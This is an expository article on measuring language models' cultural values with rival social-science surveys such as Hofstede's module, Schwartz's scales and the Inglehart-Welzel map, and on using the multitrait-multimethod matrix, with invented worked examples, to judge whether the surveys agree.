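# Agreement between rival value surveys in measuring the cultural values of language models

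## The value surveys and how a language model is scored on them

Social scientists use standard questionnaires to compare the values of different societies. People in many countries answer the same items, and researchers condense the answers into scores on a few dimensions, such as individualism or attachment to religion, so that they can rank countries or place them on a map. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) was among the first studies to put such items to language models, and many researchers have since done the same with newer models. They usually report each model's cultural position as a set of scores or map coordinates, which readers tend to understand as closeness to certain countries.

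In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, ten questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. On the resulting map, the model was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20 units, followed by Andorra at 0.21. As an invented example, suppose that the same model's scores on another respected survey, Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module, were closest to Brazil's. The two results would appear to conflict, for several possible reasons. The surveys may cover different parts of culture, in which case both results could stand. The model's answers may depend on the wording or the answer scale, whatever its values. One of the surveys may measure poorly even in people. The model may also have no settled disposition for any survey to measure.

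A value framework is a theory of which value dimensions distinguish people or societies. An instrument is a particular questionnaire or task, with its own items, response scale and scoring rule. One framework can have several instruments, and a model's position could change with the framework or the instrument. This problem predates language models. In *Congruence and Performance of Value Concepts in Social Research*, Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz (2012) asked whether two of the frameworks below are interchangeable in surveys of people.

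### Five frameworks and their instruments

The oldest of these frameworks grew out of staff surveys that IBM ran as a management tool in its subsidiaries in 72 countries between 1967 and 1973 (Hofstede, 2006, *What did GLOBE really measure*). Hofstede, a Dutch researcher of organisations, reanalysed the answers years later and described the differences between nations with four dimensions. Power distance is the degree to which less powerful people accept and expect an unequal distribution of power. Individualism is a preference for a society in which people look after themselves and their immediate families. Masculinity is a preference for achievement and assertiveness over modesty and care, and uncertainty avoidance is discomfort with ambiguous situations. Hofstede later added long-term orientation (thrift and effort for the future) and indulgence (freedom to enjoy life).

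The current questionnaire, Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013), has 24 scored items, four to a dimension. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, set out the weights for three of the dimensions. For power distance the rule amounts to

power distance = 35 × (m07 − m02) + 25 × (m20 − m23) + a constant

where each m is the mean answer of a country's respondents on a scale from 1 to 5. Items 07 and 02 concern the importance of being consulted by one's boss and of having a boss one can respect, with 1 as the most important. Item 20 is about how often subordinates fear to contradict a boss, and item 23 about whether organisations should avoid giving anyone two bosses. The weights are large. A country's mean on item 07 moves by a whole step only if opinion there shifts a great deal, whereas a single respondent moves the score by 35 points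 by choosing the next number along.

Shalom Schwartz began from a theory of motivation. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), he defines values as mental representations of goals, and derives those goals from people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with others, and the needs of groups to survive. The original theory has ten values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are compatible and opposite values conflict. For example, a person who pursues power tends to do so at the expense of universalism, the concern for the welfare of all people and of nature. Because the circle is a continuum, researchers may divide it more finely, and a later version has 19 values.

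Schwartz's two families of surveys differ in how directly they question people about their values. In the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), people choose the most and least important items from a list of abstract terms, such as "equality" or "wealth", and then rate the terms. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), they read short descriptions of a person and rate how similar that person is to themselves. Schwartz's large comparisons drew mainly on school teachers and students. A 21-item version of the PVQ is part of the European Social Survey. With both families, researchers usually work from priorities, meaning the importance of each value relative to the others. This removes the effect of a respondent's tendency to rate everything highly.

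The World Values Survey, which began in 1981, and its European sister study together use representative samples of adults in more than a hundred societies. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the questions to draw a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains it chiefly by the importance of religious doctrine in a society. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of foreigners and of different sexual orientations. Eight of the ten questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, and the justifiability of homosexuality and of abortion. The other two are short indices of "post-materialist"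 political priorities and of autonomy.

GLOBE, short for Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness, started as a study of leadership. Robert House conceived it in 1991, and about 170 collaborators then surveyed about 17,000 managers in food processing, financial services and telecommunications in 62 societies. House's team expanded Hofstede's dimensions to nine, for example by splitting collectivism into an institutional and an in-group form. *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adapted the framework to four American and four Chinese language models. Each dimension has two versions, one for how the respondent's society is and one for how it should be. Hofstede, whose own survey is a rival to GLOBE, points out that the two versions correlate negatively across countries for seven of the nine dimensions, most strongly for uncertainty avoidance (−0.62). A model could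 therefore be much like a given country on the "as is" scores and quite unlike it on the "should be" scores.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) surveys morality rather than cultural values in general, but researchers often use it alongside the other surveys. It is based on Moral Foundations Theory, according to which moral judgements arise from a few psychological foundations that cultures develop differently. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) gave models both the MFQ-2 and the ten map questions in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*. They list the questionnaire's six foundations as care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The questionnaire's designers drew on evidence from 25 populations.

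| Instrument | Items | One item, paraphrased | Response scale | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values Survey Module 2013 | 24 | How proud are you to be a citizen of your country? | Five labelled options | Six scores per country |
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 | How important is wealth to you? | −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance) | Ten values |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | 21, 40 or 57 | How much are you like a woman for whom having a good time is important? | "Not like me at all" to "very much like me" | Ten values; also 19 in the latest 57-item version |
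| Inglehart-Welzel map questions | 10 | Would more respect for authority be a good thing, a bad thing, or neither? | Differs by question: four points for happiness, ten for homosexuality | Two map coordinates |
| GLOBE | Several per dimension | Is the accepted norm in this society to plan ahead or to accept things as they are? | Seven points between two opposed statements | Eighteen scores per society |
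| MFQ-2 | 36 | Is it a virtue to care for people who have suffered? | Five points, from "does not describe me at all" to "describes me extremely well" | Six averages, of six items each |

### Placing a model on the Inglehart-Welzel map

The map is one of the most common ways of reporting a model's culture, and its scoring is the least transparent. Tao and colleagues took 393,536 individual sets of human answers from the surveys of 2005 to 2022. They standardised each of the ten questions by subtracting the average answer and dividing by the standard deviation, so that questions with four options and questions with ten are on the same scale. They then ran a principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the answers that capture as much as possible of the variation between respondents. Next, they used varimax rotation to turn the axes so that each question belongs mainly to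 one of them. The first two components captured 39% of the variation and correspond to the two axes of the map.

A fixed formula from the World Values Survey Association brings the components to the scale of the published map:

x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

Here x is the position between survival and self-expression values, and y is the position between traditional and secular-rational values. A country's point is the average of its respondents' rescaled scores, taken first within each survey year and then across years. Tao and colleagues obtained points for 107 countries and territories. They left out five others, including Egypt and Qatar, because each had no valid answers to at least one of the ten questions.

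The model first receives a line that describes the respondent, "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question", followed by the question, the answer options, and an instruction to reply with a number only and give no reasons. Tao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero. They repeated each question with ten versions of the opening line, in which "average human being" became "typical person", "individual", "world citizen" and so on. They read the replies and, where a model had answered in a sentence, extracted the number by hand. They counted refusals as missing values.

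The model's ten numbers next go through the machinery built for people. Each is standardised with the human mean and standard deviation, not the model's own, and the weights from the human analysis turn the ten results into two component scores. The same formula rescales them, and the average over the ten opening lines is the model's position. Its distance from a country is the ordinary straight-line distance,

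d = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²]

and the nearest country is the one with the smallest d.

A country's point on the map is an average of people who disagree with one another, which pulls it towards the middle, but a model's point comes from what is in effect one respondent. Suppose people average 4 on a question with ten options, with a standard deviation of 3. A model that answers 10 receives a standardised score of +2, which a country could match only if every respondent there also answered 10. Greco and colleagues saw this effect when they scored tens of thousands of invented characters played by a model. The characters spread over a much wider area than the countries do.

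The map also discards information. Its two components account for only 39% of the variation, so two models can share a point and still differ on many of the questions, as Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) note in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, which uses the map. The procedure requires answers to all ten questions. Two of the twelve models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested, Llama3.1-8B and AceGPT-7B, received no position because they declined to answer some of them. Llama3.1-8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, which was built for Arabic speakers, declined the one on national pride.

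Studies that use the same ten questions do not always follow the same steps. Tao and colleagues ran the components analysis on individual people's answers. Nguyen and Ahmad later ran it on the mean answers of 88 countries but applied the same constants, 1.81 and 1.61. Components of country means can differ in weights or spread from components of individual answers, so distances in the two studies may not be on the same scale.

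Scoring on the other instruments is usually simpler, because the model's answers go straight into the instrument's own averages or formulas. Studies also differ in how they compare models with countries. Arora and colleagues tested an earlier generation of models that fill in a missing word. They turned each survey item into a sentence with a gap, such as one about how important it is to have enough time for home life, and measured how much more probable the model made "important" than "unimportant". They did this in 13 languages, each standing for a country, and then checked whether the models' scores put the 13 countries in the same order as the surveys did. A model can get this order right even if all its scores are far too high, but the same error would distort its distance from the countries on a map. Two studies may therefore reach different conclusions about the same model just because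 they use different methods of comparison.

### Societies, individuals and a model that is neither

Hofstede's dimensions describe societies. The formula for power distance uses country means, and its four items belong together only if they rise and fall together from one country to the next. They don't have to vary together among people within a country. Countries where subordinates are often afraid of their bosses may well also be countries where people care little about being consulted, even if the frightened employees within each country care about it as much as anyone else. Power distance would then be a sound description of nations but provide almost no information about a single person. The Inglehart-Welzel axes also describe differences between societies, although coordinates can be calculated from any individual's answers. GLOBE's scores describe societies too.

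Schwartz's ten values, by contrast, are the goals of individual people, and a PVQ profile is meaningful for a single respondent. (Schwartz devised separate dimensions for comparing nations.) The moral foundations are also characteristics of individuals, and the MFQ-2 measures them by asking whether statements describe the respondent.

A language model fits neither description. It has no population whose answers could be averaged, so a researcher who scores it on the Values Survey Module puts a single set of answers into a formula meant for the means of at least 50 people. The questions also assume that the respondent has a boss, a job and a country to be proud of, or, in GLOBE, lives in "this society." Schwartz's values can be scored for a single respondent, which avoids the averaging problem, but the theory behind them derives values from the needs of a living organism. A model that complies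 with the line about an average human being may be reporting what it has learned about people in general rather than any leaning of its own.

Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing applied to models, call this the problem of construct equivalence, which is whether a term such as "values" means the same for a model as for a person. They treat a model's "values" as systematic patterns in its responses and make no claim about a psychological state behind them. This avoids much confusion but leaves open how far a pattern extends. If individualism in a model is a pattern in its answers to four questions about jobs, nobody knows in advance whether the pattern extends to other questions.

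Comparing results with published country scores raises a further difficulty, which Hofstede often met among users of the survey. In *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013), he criticised two researchers who had given the module to 329 students at a university in Sharjah and were surprised that the results did not match his scores for Arab countries, which came from IBM employees around 1970. He argued that only matched samples, alike in everything except nationality, are comparable. A new population cannot be expected to reproduce the published scores, though it will usually reproduce the differences between countries. A language model differs from IBM employees of 1970 much more than students in Sharjah do. By Hofstede's reasoning, matching a model to the country with the nearest published scores is therefore a misuse of the module, while comparing several models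 with each other under identical conditions is easier to defend.

### Reliability and validity

In psychological testing, reliability is how closely a test's results repeat when nothing relevant has changed, and validity is how well the test measures what its users want to measure. A reliable arithmetic test gives a pupil much the same mark on Monday and on Tuesday, but if the problems are long and wordy, the marks on both days may reflect reading more than arithmetic.

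Gerlach and Eriksson tested three scales of the Values Survey Module, for individualism, power distance and indulgence, on 22,863 people in 57 countries. To assess reliability, they calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items of one scale move together. Researchers commonly look for a value above 0.70. The three scales scored 0.04, −0.71 and 0.31 respectively. A negative value means that items that should rise together tend to move in opposite directions. To assess validity, they compared their country scores with the published scores for the same dimensions and found correlations of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.28. They had regarded anything under 0.40 as inadequate.

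Most of the participants were students, and Hofstede had earlier attributed similar findings about the 1994 version to poorly matched samples. He also argued that the scales must be reliable because the validity of the country scores was well established. But when Gerlach and Eriksson repeated the analysis with only women students aged 18 to 28, a much more uniform group, the reliability figures hardly improved. The original 1980 scales were far more reliable, at 0.84 for power distance and 0.77 for individualism, but they contained different items. The doubts about the module that researchers now give to language models seem well founded. Schwartz reports higher average reliability for his own instruments, from 0.57 for the 21-item PVQ to 0.77 for the newest version when scored for ten values, though his figures come from individuals and the others from countries. A mismatch between a model's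 Hofstede scores and its place on the Inglehart-Welzel map therefore does not necessarily indicate a problem with the model.

A model's answers are reliable if they stay about the same when a researcher reruns the questionnaire or changes a word that should not matter. Nguyen and Ahmad stress that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. A model that always chose the first option would be perfectly reliable, but researchers could learn nothing about its values from its scores. Agreement between two frameworks is evidence of validity, but it is hard to interpret until each instrument gives nearly the same result when used twice on the same model.

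## The multitrait-multimethod test and its use on language models

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, developed what became psychology's standard procedure for comparing rival tests of the same characteristic. They treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. The trait is the characteristic the researcher wants to measure, here a value disposition such as individualism. The method is everything else that affects the score, including the wording, response format, scoring rule and, for a language model, the prompt.

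A single instrument cannot separate a trait from the effect of the method used to measure it. A model with a high score for individualism may have an individualistic disposition, or it may just tend to choose high numbers. Adding a second instrument for individualism helps little, since the scores may agree only because both instruments use the same kind of rating scale. Campbell and Fiske therefore required at least two traits and at least two methods, with every method applied to every trait. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is the table of all correlations among the resulting scores.

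### Four kinds of correlation

| Correlation | Trait | Method | Campbell and Fiske's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Same | Same | Monotrait-monomethod |
| Convergent | Same | Different | Monotrait-heteromethod |
| Shared-method | Different | Same | Heterotrait-monomethod |
| Baseline | Different | Different | Heterotrait-heteromethod |

Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Agreement between two questionnaires with the same rating scale is therefore weaker evidence of validity than agreement between a questionnaire and a record of behaviour.

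They then set four requirements:

1. The convergent correlations should differ clearly from zero and be large enough to justify further work.
2. Each convergent correlation should be higher than the baseline correlations in its row and column.
3. Each should also be higher than the shared-method correlations of the two scores that it connects.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whatever the method.

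Meeting the first requirement is evidence of convergent validity, or how closely different instruments for the same trait agree. The other three concern discriminant validity, or how distinct the measures of different traits are. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a modern restatement, adds that the average correlation between traits should be about the same for every method. A large difference suggests that at least one method heavily affects the scores.

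A study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed shows why the test needs more than one trait. Classmates rated each child's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and the children also took a word-association test of the same four qualities. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the word-test scores for courtesy. For the other three qualities, the correlation between ratings and test scores was at most 0.16. Classmates seem to have formed one general impression of each child that influenced all four ratings, so a researcher who had only the ratings could have mistakenly concluded that courteous children tend to be honest.

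Low correlations between different traits, the evidence for discriminant validity, also mean little unless the instruments converge when measuring the same trait. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares psychological profiles from two automated methods, SEANCE and LangExtract. It reports an average convergent correlation of 0.06 and similarly low correlations between different traits, and interprets the latter as a sign that neither method confuses distinct constructs. But two sets of random numbers would also produce low correlations of both kinds.

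### Trait, method and error

Later researchers put the idea into an equation. Eid, in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*, describes the usual form, in which each score is a sum of three parts:

score = trait part + method part + error

Y_ik = λ_ik T_i + γ_ik M_k + E_ik

Here Y_ik is the score for trait i from method k. T_i is the trait, M_k is the effect of the method, and E_ik is random error. The loadings λ and γ are the strengths with which the trait and the method affect the score. If everything is in standard units and the traits are unrelated to the methods, two instruments for the same trait will correlate at

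r = λ₁λ₂ + γ₁γ₂ r_M

where r_M is the correlation between the two method effects. The first product is agreement that comes from the trait, and the second is agreement that comes from whatever the methods have in common. When the methods have nothing in common, the second product disappears. This is why Campbell and Fiske wanted methods to be as different as possible.

In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose the same decomposition for evaluating language models. They point out that leaderboards with a single score per model implicitly set the method part to zero. They sort nine existing measures, such as instability under paraphrase and under translation, by trait and method. Their table contains no correlations and doesn't apply each method to each trait, so it can't yet be used to check the four requirements.

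Researchers usually estimate the parts of each score with confirmatory factor analysis. They specify which trait and which method lie behind each score, and a program looks for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. Unlike inspecting the matrix by eye, this separates random error from the method effect, estimates how much of each score is due to the trait, and allows formal tests.

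The model that follows the equation most closely, with correlated traits and correlated methods, often cannot be estimated. A model is identified if only one set of values for its unknowns fits the data. With two traits and three instruments, this model is not identified, because the six scores give 15 correlations and there are 16 unknowns: six trait loadings, six method loadings, one correlation between the traits and three between the methods. A third trait gives 36 correlations for 24 unknowns, which is enough in principle, but estimation still often fails. *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* reports estimation problems in 17 of 18 published matrices. Marsh and colleagues note that the failures, which include impossible negative variances, occur even with data simulated from this model.

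Simpler versions assume the methods are uncorrelated, leave out one method, or replace the method effects with correlated errors. They are easier to estimate, but each assumes something about the methods that the researcher would rather test, and specialists disagree about which to use. Marsh and colleagues prefer to estimate a matrix of correlations corrected for error and test Campbell and Fiske's requirements on it directly, which they demonstrate with 18,047 students. Researchers comparing 20 language models have too few cases for any of these techniques and will usually have to use the uncorrected matrix.

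### A worked example

The following matrix uses invented data. Twenty language models complete three instruments, and each instrument scores them on individualism and secularism. Instruments A and B are agree-disagree questionnaires from rival frameworks. Instrument C is a free-text task in which the models advise users and human coders score the advice. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and convergent correlations are in bold.

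| | A: individualism | A: secularism | B: individualism | B: secularism | C: individualism | C: secularism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: individualism | (0.80) | | | | | |
| A: secularism | 0.53 | (0.80) | | | | |
| B: individualism | **0.54** | 0.29 | (0.75) | | | |
| B: secularism | 0.29 | **0.52** | 0.51 | (0.75) | | |
| C: individualism | **0.35** | 0.06 | **0.32** | 0.06 | (0.60) | |
| C: secularism | 0.07 | **0.33** | 0.07 | **0.30** | 0.32 | (0.60) |

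With 20 models, a convergent correlation has to reach about 0.44 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. The two correlations between the questionnaires, 0.54 and 0.52, exceed this threshold. The four correlations with the free-text task are all positive but fall below it.

Every convergent correlation is higher than the baseline correlations in the same row and column, as it should be. But the baseline correlations are 0.29 between the two questionnaires and only 0.06 or 0.07 between a questionnaire and the free-text task. The traits are the same throughout, so the difference is probably due to the agree-disagree format. A model that tends to agree will get higher scores for both traits on both questionnaires.

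The convergent correlations do not clearly exceed the shared-method correlations. Individualism on questionnaire A correlates at 0.54 with individualism on B, and at 0.53 with secularism on A. For secularism, the convergent correlation is 0.52, below that 0.53. The shortfall is larger on the free-text task, where individualism correlates at 0.35 with individualism on A. A score from questionnaire A therefore depends at least as much on the questionnaire as on the trait it is named for. A proper test of the pattern of relations between traits needs at least three traits. Two traits have only one relation, so a researcher can check only that it's positive everywhere.

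A researcher with only the questionnaires would probably have reported that two rival frameworks agree, at 0.54. Because the matrix is invented, the true composition of that figure is available. The trait loadings are 0.60 and 0.55, the method loadings are 0.66 and 0.65, and the methods correlate at 0.50:

0.60 × 0.55 + 0.66 × 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.33 + 0.21 = 0.54

Almost two-fifths of the apparent agreement comes from the format.

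### Unreliable scores and few models

Random error weakens correlations, so the 0.35 between questionnaire A and the free-text task understates how closely the underlying dispositions are related. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

0.35 / √(0.80 × 0.60) = 0.35 / 0.69 ≈ 0.51

An instrument's reliability also limits how strongly it can correlate with any other measure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40. Its correlation with even a perfectly reliable criterion cannot exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. A modest correlation between two value surveys may therefore be close to the highest possible given their reliabilities.

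The corrected figure is no more certain than the original. Statisticians calculate a confidence interval for a correlation by converting it to Fisher's z, whose standard error depends only on the number of cases. For a correlation of 0.35, z is 0.365, and with 20 models the standard error is 1/√17, or 0.243. The 95% limits are 0.365 ± 1.96 × 0.243, which convert back to correlations of −0.11 and 0.69. If the reliabilities are taken as exact, the corrected interval runs from −0.16 to 0.99, so the data are compatible with anything from no agreement to almost perfect agreement.

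This is a realistic number of models. With only eight, as in the GLOBE study by Karinshak and colleagues, the interval around 0.35 would run from −0.47 to 0.85. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports an interval of −0.18 to 0.70 around one correlation of 0.40. Narrowing the interval around 0.35 to about 0.25 to 0.45 would require some 300 independent models.

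The corrected correlation also depends on how reliability is measured. If a researcher reruns each questionnaire with identical prompts at temperature zero, the answers will barely change, the reliabilities will be near 1, and the correction will barely raise the correlation above 0.35. If the researcher rewords the prompts between runs, the reliabilities will usually be lower and the corrected correlation higher. The second procedure is appropriate for a claim about a disposition that should survive rewording. Campbell and Fiske also warn that correlations and reliabilities both shrink when the cases differ little on a trait, and chat models from competing companies may well score similarly on, say, the importance of religion.

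### When the theory changes along with the method

Campbell and Fiske's design requires measuring the same trait with different methods. This is seldom possible with rival value frameworks. For example, a researcher who moves from Hofstede's module to the Inglehart-Welzel map changes the theory, items, response scale and scoring at once.

Campbell and Fiske list three explanations for why two methods fail to converge: neither measures the trait adequately, one measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing and responses are specific to each test. When the methods come from rival frameworks, there is a fourth explanation: both instruments work well, but the two theories describe different dimensions. Only the first three would count against an instrument or the idea of a general disposition. A high correlation is also ambiguous, because it may come from a shared rating format.

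In some designs, it isn't obvious which factor is the trait and which is the method. Campbell and Fiske took six subtests from a 1936 study that measured memory, comprehension and vocabulary, each with both social and abstract content. When they treated social intelligence as a trait and the three skills as methods, the social subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, lower than the baseline correlations, so the data did not support social intelligence as a separate dimension. When they instead treated the skills as traits and the type of content as the method, comprehension and vocabulary showed some validity. For this reason, Marsh and colleagues recommend treating traits and methods symmetrically. A value framework can likewise be treated as a method for measuring a general cultural leaning or as a distinct theory with its own traits, and the researcher should decide which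 before looking at the correlations.

Researchers who study AI benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) scored 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or bias. They note that two reasoning benchmarks may fail to correlate because one is invalid or because their designers understood reasoning differently. Correlations within the same safety concept were often weak, and benchmarks with similar designs, such as the same score format, sometimes correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, ranked the models much as reasoning tests did, and less like other bias tests. Cultural value surveys could easily have similar problems, because researchers choose them, like benchmarks,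 by name and tradition.

One remedy is to test every framework in every elicitation format, the form in which the model gives its answers. For example, the researcher can turn each framework's content into both a rating questionnaire and a set of forced choices, then give every version to every model. Framework and format then vary separately, so the researcher can compare results across frameworks and across formats.

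| Same framework, different formats | Different frameworks, same format | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores agree | Scores agree | Both frameworks capture a common disposition |
| Scores agree | Scores disagree | The frameworks measure different constructs |
| Scores disagree | Scores agree | The common format produces the agreement |
| Scores disagree | Scores disagree | No evidence of a disposition beyond the single instrument |

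In the first case the scores should also agree when the framework and the format both change. The design is practical, since two frameworks, two formats and two traits need only eight scores per model. However, it is hard to rewrite the items for a new format without changing what they mean. For example, a forced choice between wealth and equality measures their relative importance, whereas a model that rates them separately could rate both as highly important.

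Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, applied the cross-format part of this design to personality rather than cultural values. They had models play 75 well-known characters and public figures, as well as 200 users reconstructed from chat logs. Each persona rated itself on 18 items, chose between options in 30 scenarios, and answered 18 open questions in writing; another model graded the written answers. All three formats covered the same six facets of personality. Across formats, scores for the same facet agreed more than scores for different facets in 68%, 75% and 63% of the comparisons in the three datasets. Zhang and colleagues argue that a response style that moved all the facets together would not have produced this separation. They concede that it does not show how much of the agreement comes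 from the persona and how much from the style of the underlying model.

The other remedy is to compare the correlation across models with the correlation in human data. Suppose two scales from rival frameworks correlate at 0.60 across countries. A correlation of 0.55 across models would then be unremarkable, because the scales differ about as much in people. A correlation of 0.05 would need an explanation specific to models, such as response bias or a narrow range of scores. Without the human figure, a researcher might mistake an ordinary difference between two theories for a defect in the models.

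However, human-like correlations can arise for trivial reasons. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) compares simulated respondents' correlations between personality and four other characteristics, such as grit and self-esteem, with published human results. The simulated pattern matched the human one at 0.87 on average. A "halo" pattern, which uses no information from the model and assumes only that all desirable traits go together, reached 0.82. The model did better than the halo only for grit and procrastination, where a single trait, conscientiousness, accounts for most of the human pattern. A comparison of value surveys should therefore include pairs of values for which a general tendency to give approved answers would produce the wrong correlation.

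### Models, personas, languages or runs

A correlation needs a set of cases that vary. In Campbell and Fiske's examples, the cases are usually people. Studies of language models have used the same statistical terms for correlations across different kinds of cases, so their results answer different questions.

If the cases are models, the correlation indicates whether two instruments agree about how models differ. This is the closest counterpart to the human test and the relevant one for claims that one model is more individualistic than another. If the cases are personas, which are descriptions of people that a single model is asked to play, the correlation indicates whether the model plays each persona consistently across the two instruments. A model with no leaning of its own could do this perfectly. If the cases are languages, the correlation indicates whether changing the language shifts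 the scores on both instruments in parallel. A parallel shift may reveal cultural associations in the training text, but it doesn't establish that the model holds a position in every language.

Repeated runs are the least informative choice. A model that always gives the same answers has no variation to correlate, however firm its disposition. If the answers do vary, the correlation only shows whether random fluctuations coincide. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, found that changing the temperature or the random seed produced little variation. They got more by giving each run a random answer to a random first question and letting the model continue from there, so the variation in their data started with the researchers' random answers. They also use "convergent validity" for a different property, the agreement of items within a single questionnaire.

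Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns against treating individual responses as if they were independent participants. If a researcher asks each of five models the same question 200 times, a comparison between models still has five cases, not 1,000, although the repetition makes each model's average more precise. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five independent models as descriptions of those models only.

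The number of models usually overstates the effective sample size. Models from one family often share training data, a base model and fine-tuning methods, so their answers resemble each other for reasons unrelated to whether the two surveys agree. Suppose 20 models come from five families of four, and their scores correlate at 0.8 within families on both surveys. By a standard approximation, the variance of a correlation near zero grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.92. The 20 models then provide about as much information as seven unrelated ones, and the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.35 widens to between −0.55 and 0.87.

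Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models came from 31 families, dealt with this by resampling whole families when they calculated confidence intervals. Contreras removed one developer's models at a time to see whether any conclusion depended on them. Both techniques can reveal when a result depends on a single company's models, but neither adds independent cases.

### Agreement on ranking and on the nearest country

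A correlation reflects the order and spacing of scores but not their general level. If three models score 60, 70 and 80 for individualism on one instrument and 20, 30 and 40 on another, both scored from 0 to 100, the correlation is 1. Yet all three models would fall among individualistic countries on the first instrument and among collectivist countries on the second.

The concordance correlation is a stricter statistic that penalises such differences:

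concordance = 2 r s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations and m₁ and m₂ are the means. For the three models it equals 200/1,800, or 0.11. The gap is smaller in real data but by no means negligible. When Zhang and colleagues compared self-ratings with free-text answers, the average correlation across personas was 0.71 for the well-known characters and 0.67 for one set of chat users. The concordance figures were 0.59 and 0.49.

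Two instruments can also agree on the nearest country when their scores are barely correlated. If every model lies close to Finland on both maps, the small differences between models may be random, leaving a correlation close to zero. A researcher who saw only the correlation would conclude that the instruments disagree. Neither statistic is better in general. The correlation is useful for choosing between models because it measures whether the instruments rank them similarly, but describing a model as culturally Nordic requires knowing its position.

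Concordance requires a common scale, which Hofstede's scores and map coordinates do not have. A researcher can create one by ranking the same 50 countries by their distance from the model on each instrument, then comparing the two rankings. Comparing the full rankings, or at least the nearest ten countries, is safer than comparing only the nearest country, since two countries may be almost equally close, as Finland and Andorra were to GPT-4o. To apply the human standard of comparison, the researcher finds each country's nearest neighbour under both frameworks and counts how often the two match. If they match for only a third of countries, a model whose nearest country changes with the framework is behaving much as a country would.

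### Two personality inventories and 18 models

The best-known application of the matrix to language models concerns personality. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two inventories of the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). They used the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which comes from a different research tradition. The models included versions of PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT that newer systems have since surpassed.

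Serapio-García and colleagues used prompts as the cases. They combined 50 short biographical descriptions, such as one mentioning a fondness for remodelling homes, with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, producing 1,250 simulated respondents per model. They gave the model each item separately and recorded the answer option to which it assigned the highest probability. They then calculated the correlations within each model, and considered discriminant validity adequate if convergent correlations exceeded the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average.

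| Model | Training | Average convergent correlation | Average margin over correlations between different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Instruction-tuned | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Instruction-tuned | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.51 |
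| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | 0.90 | 0.48 |

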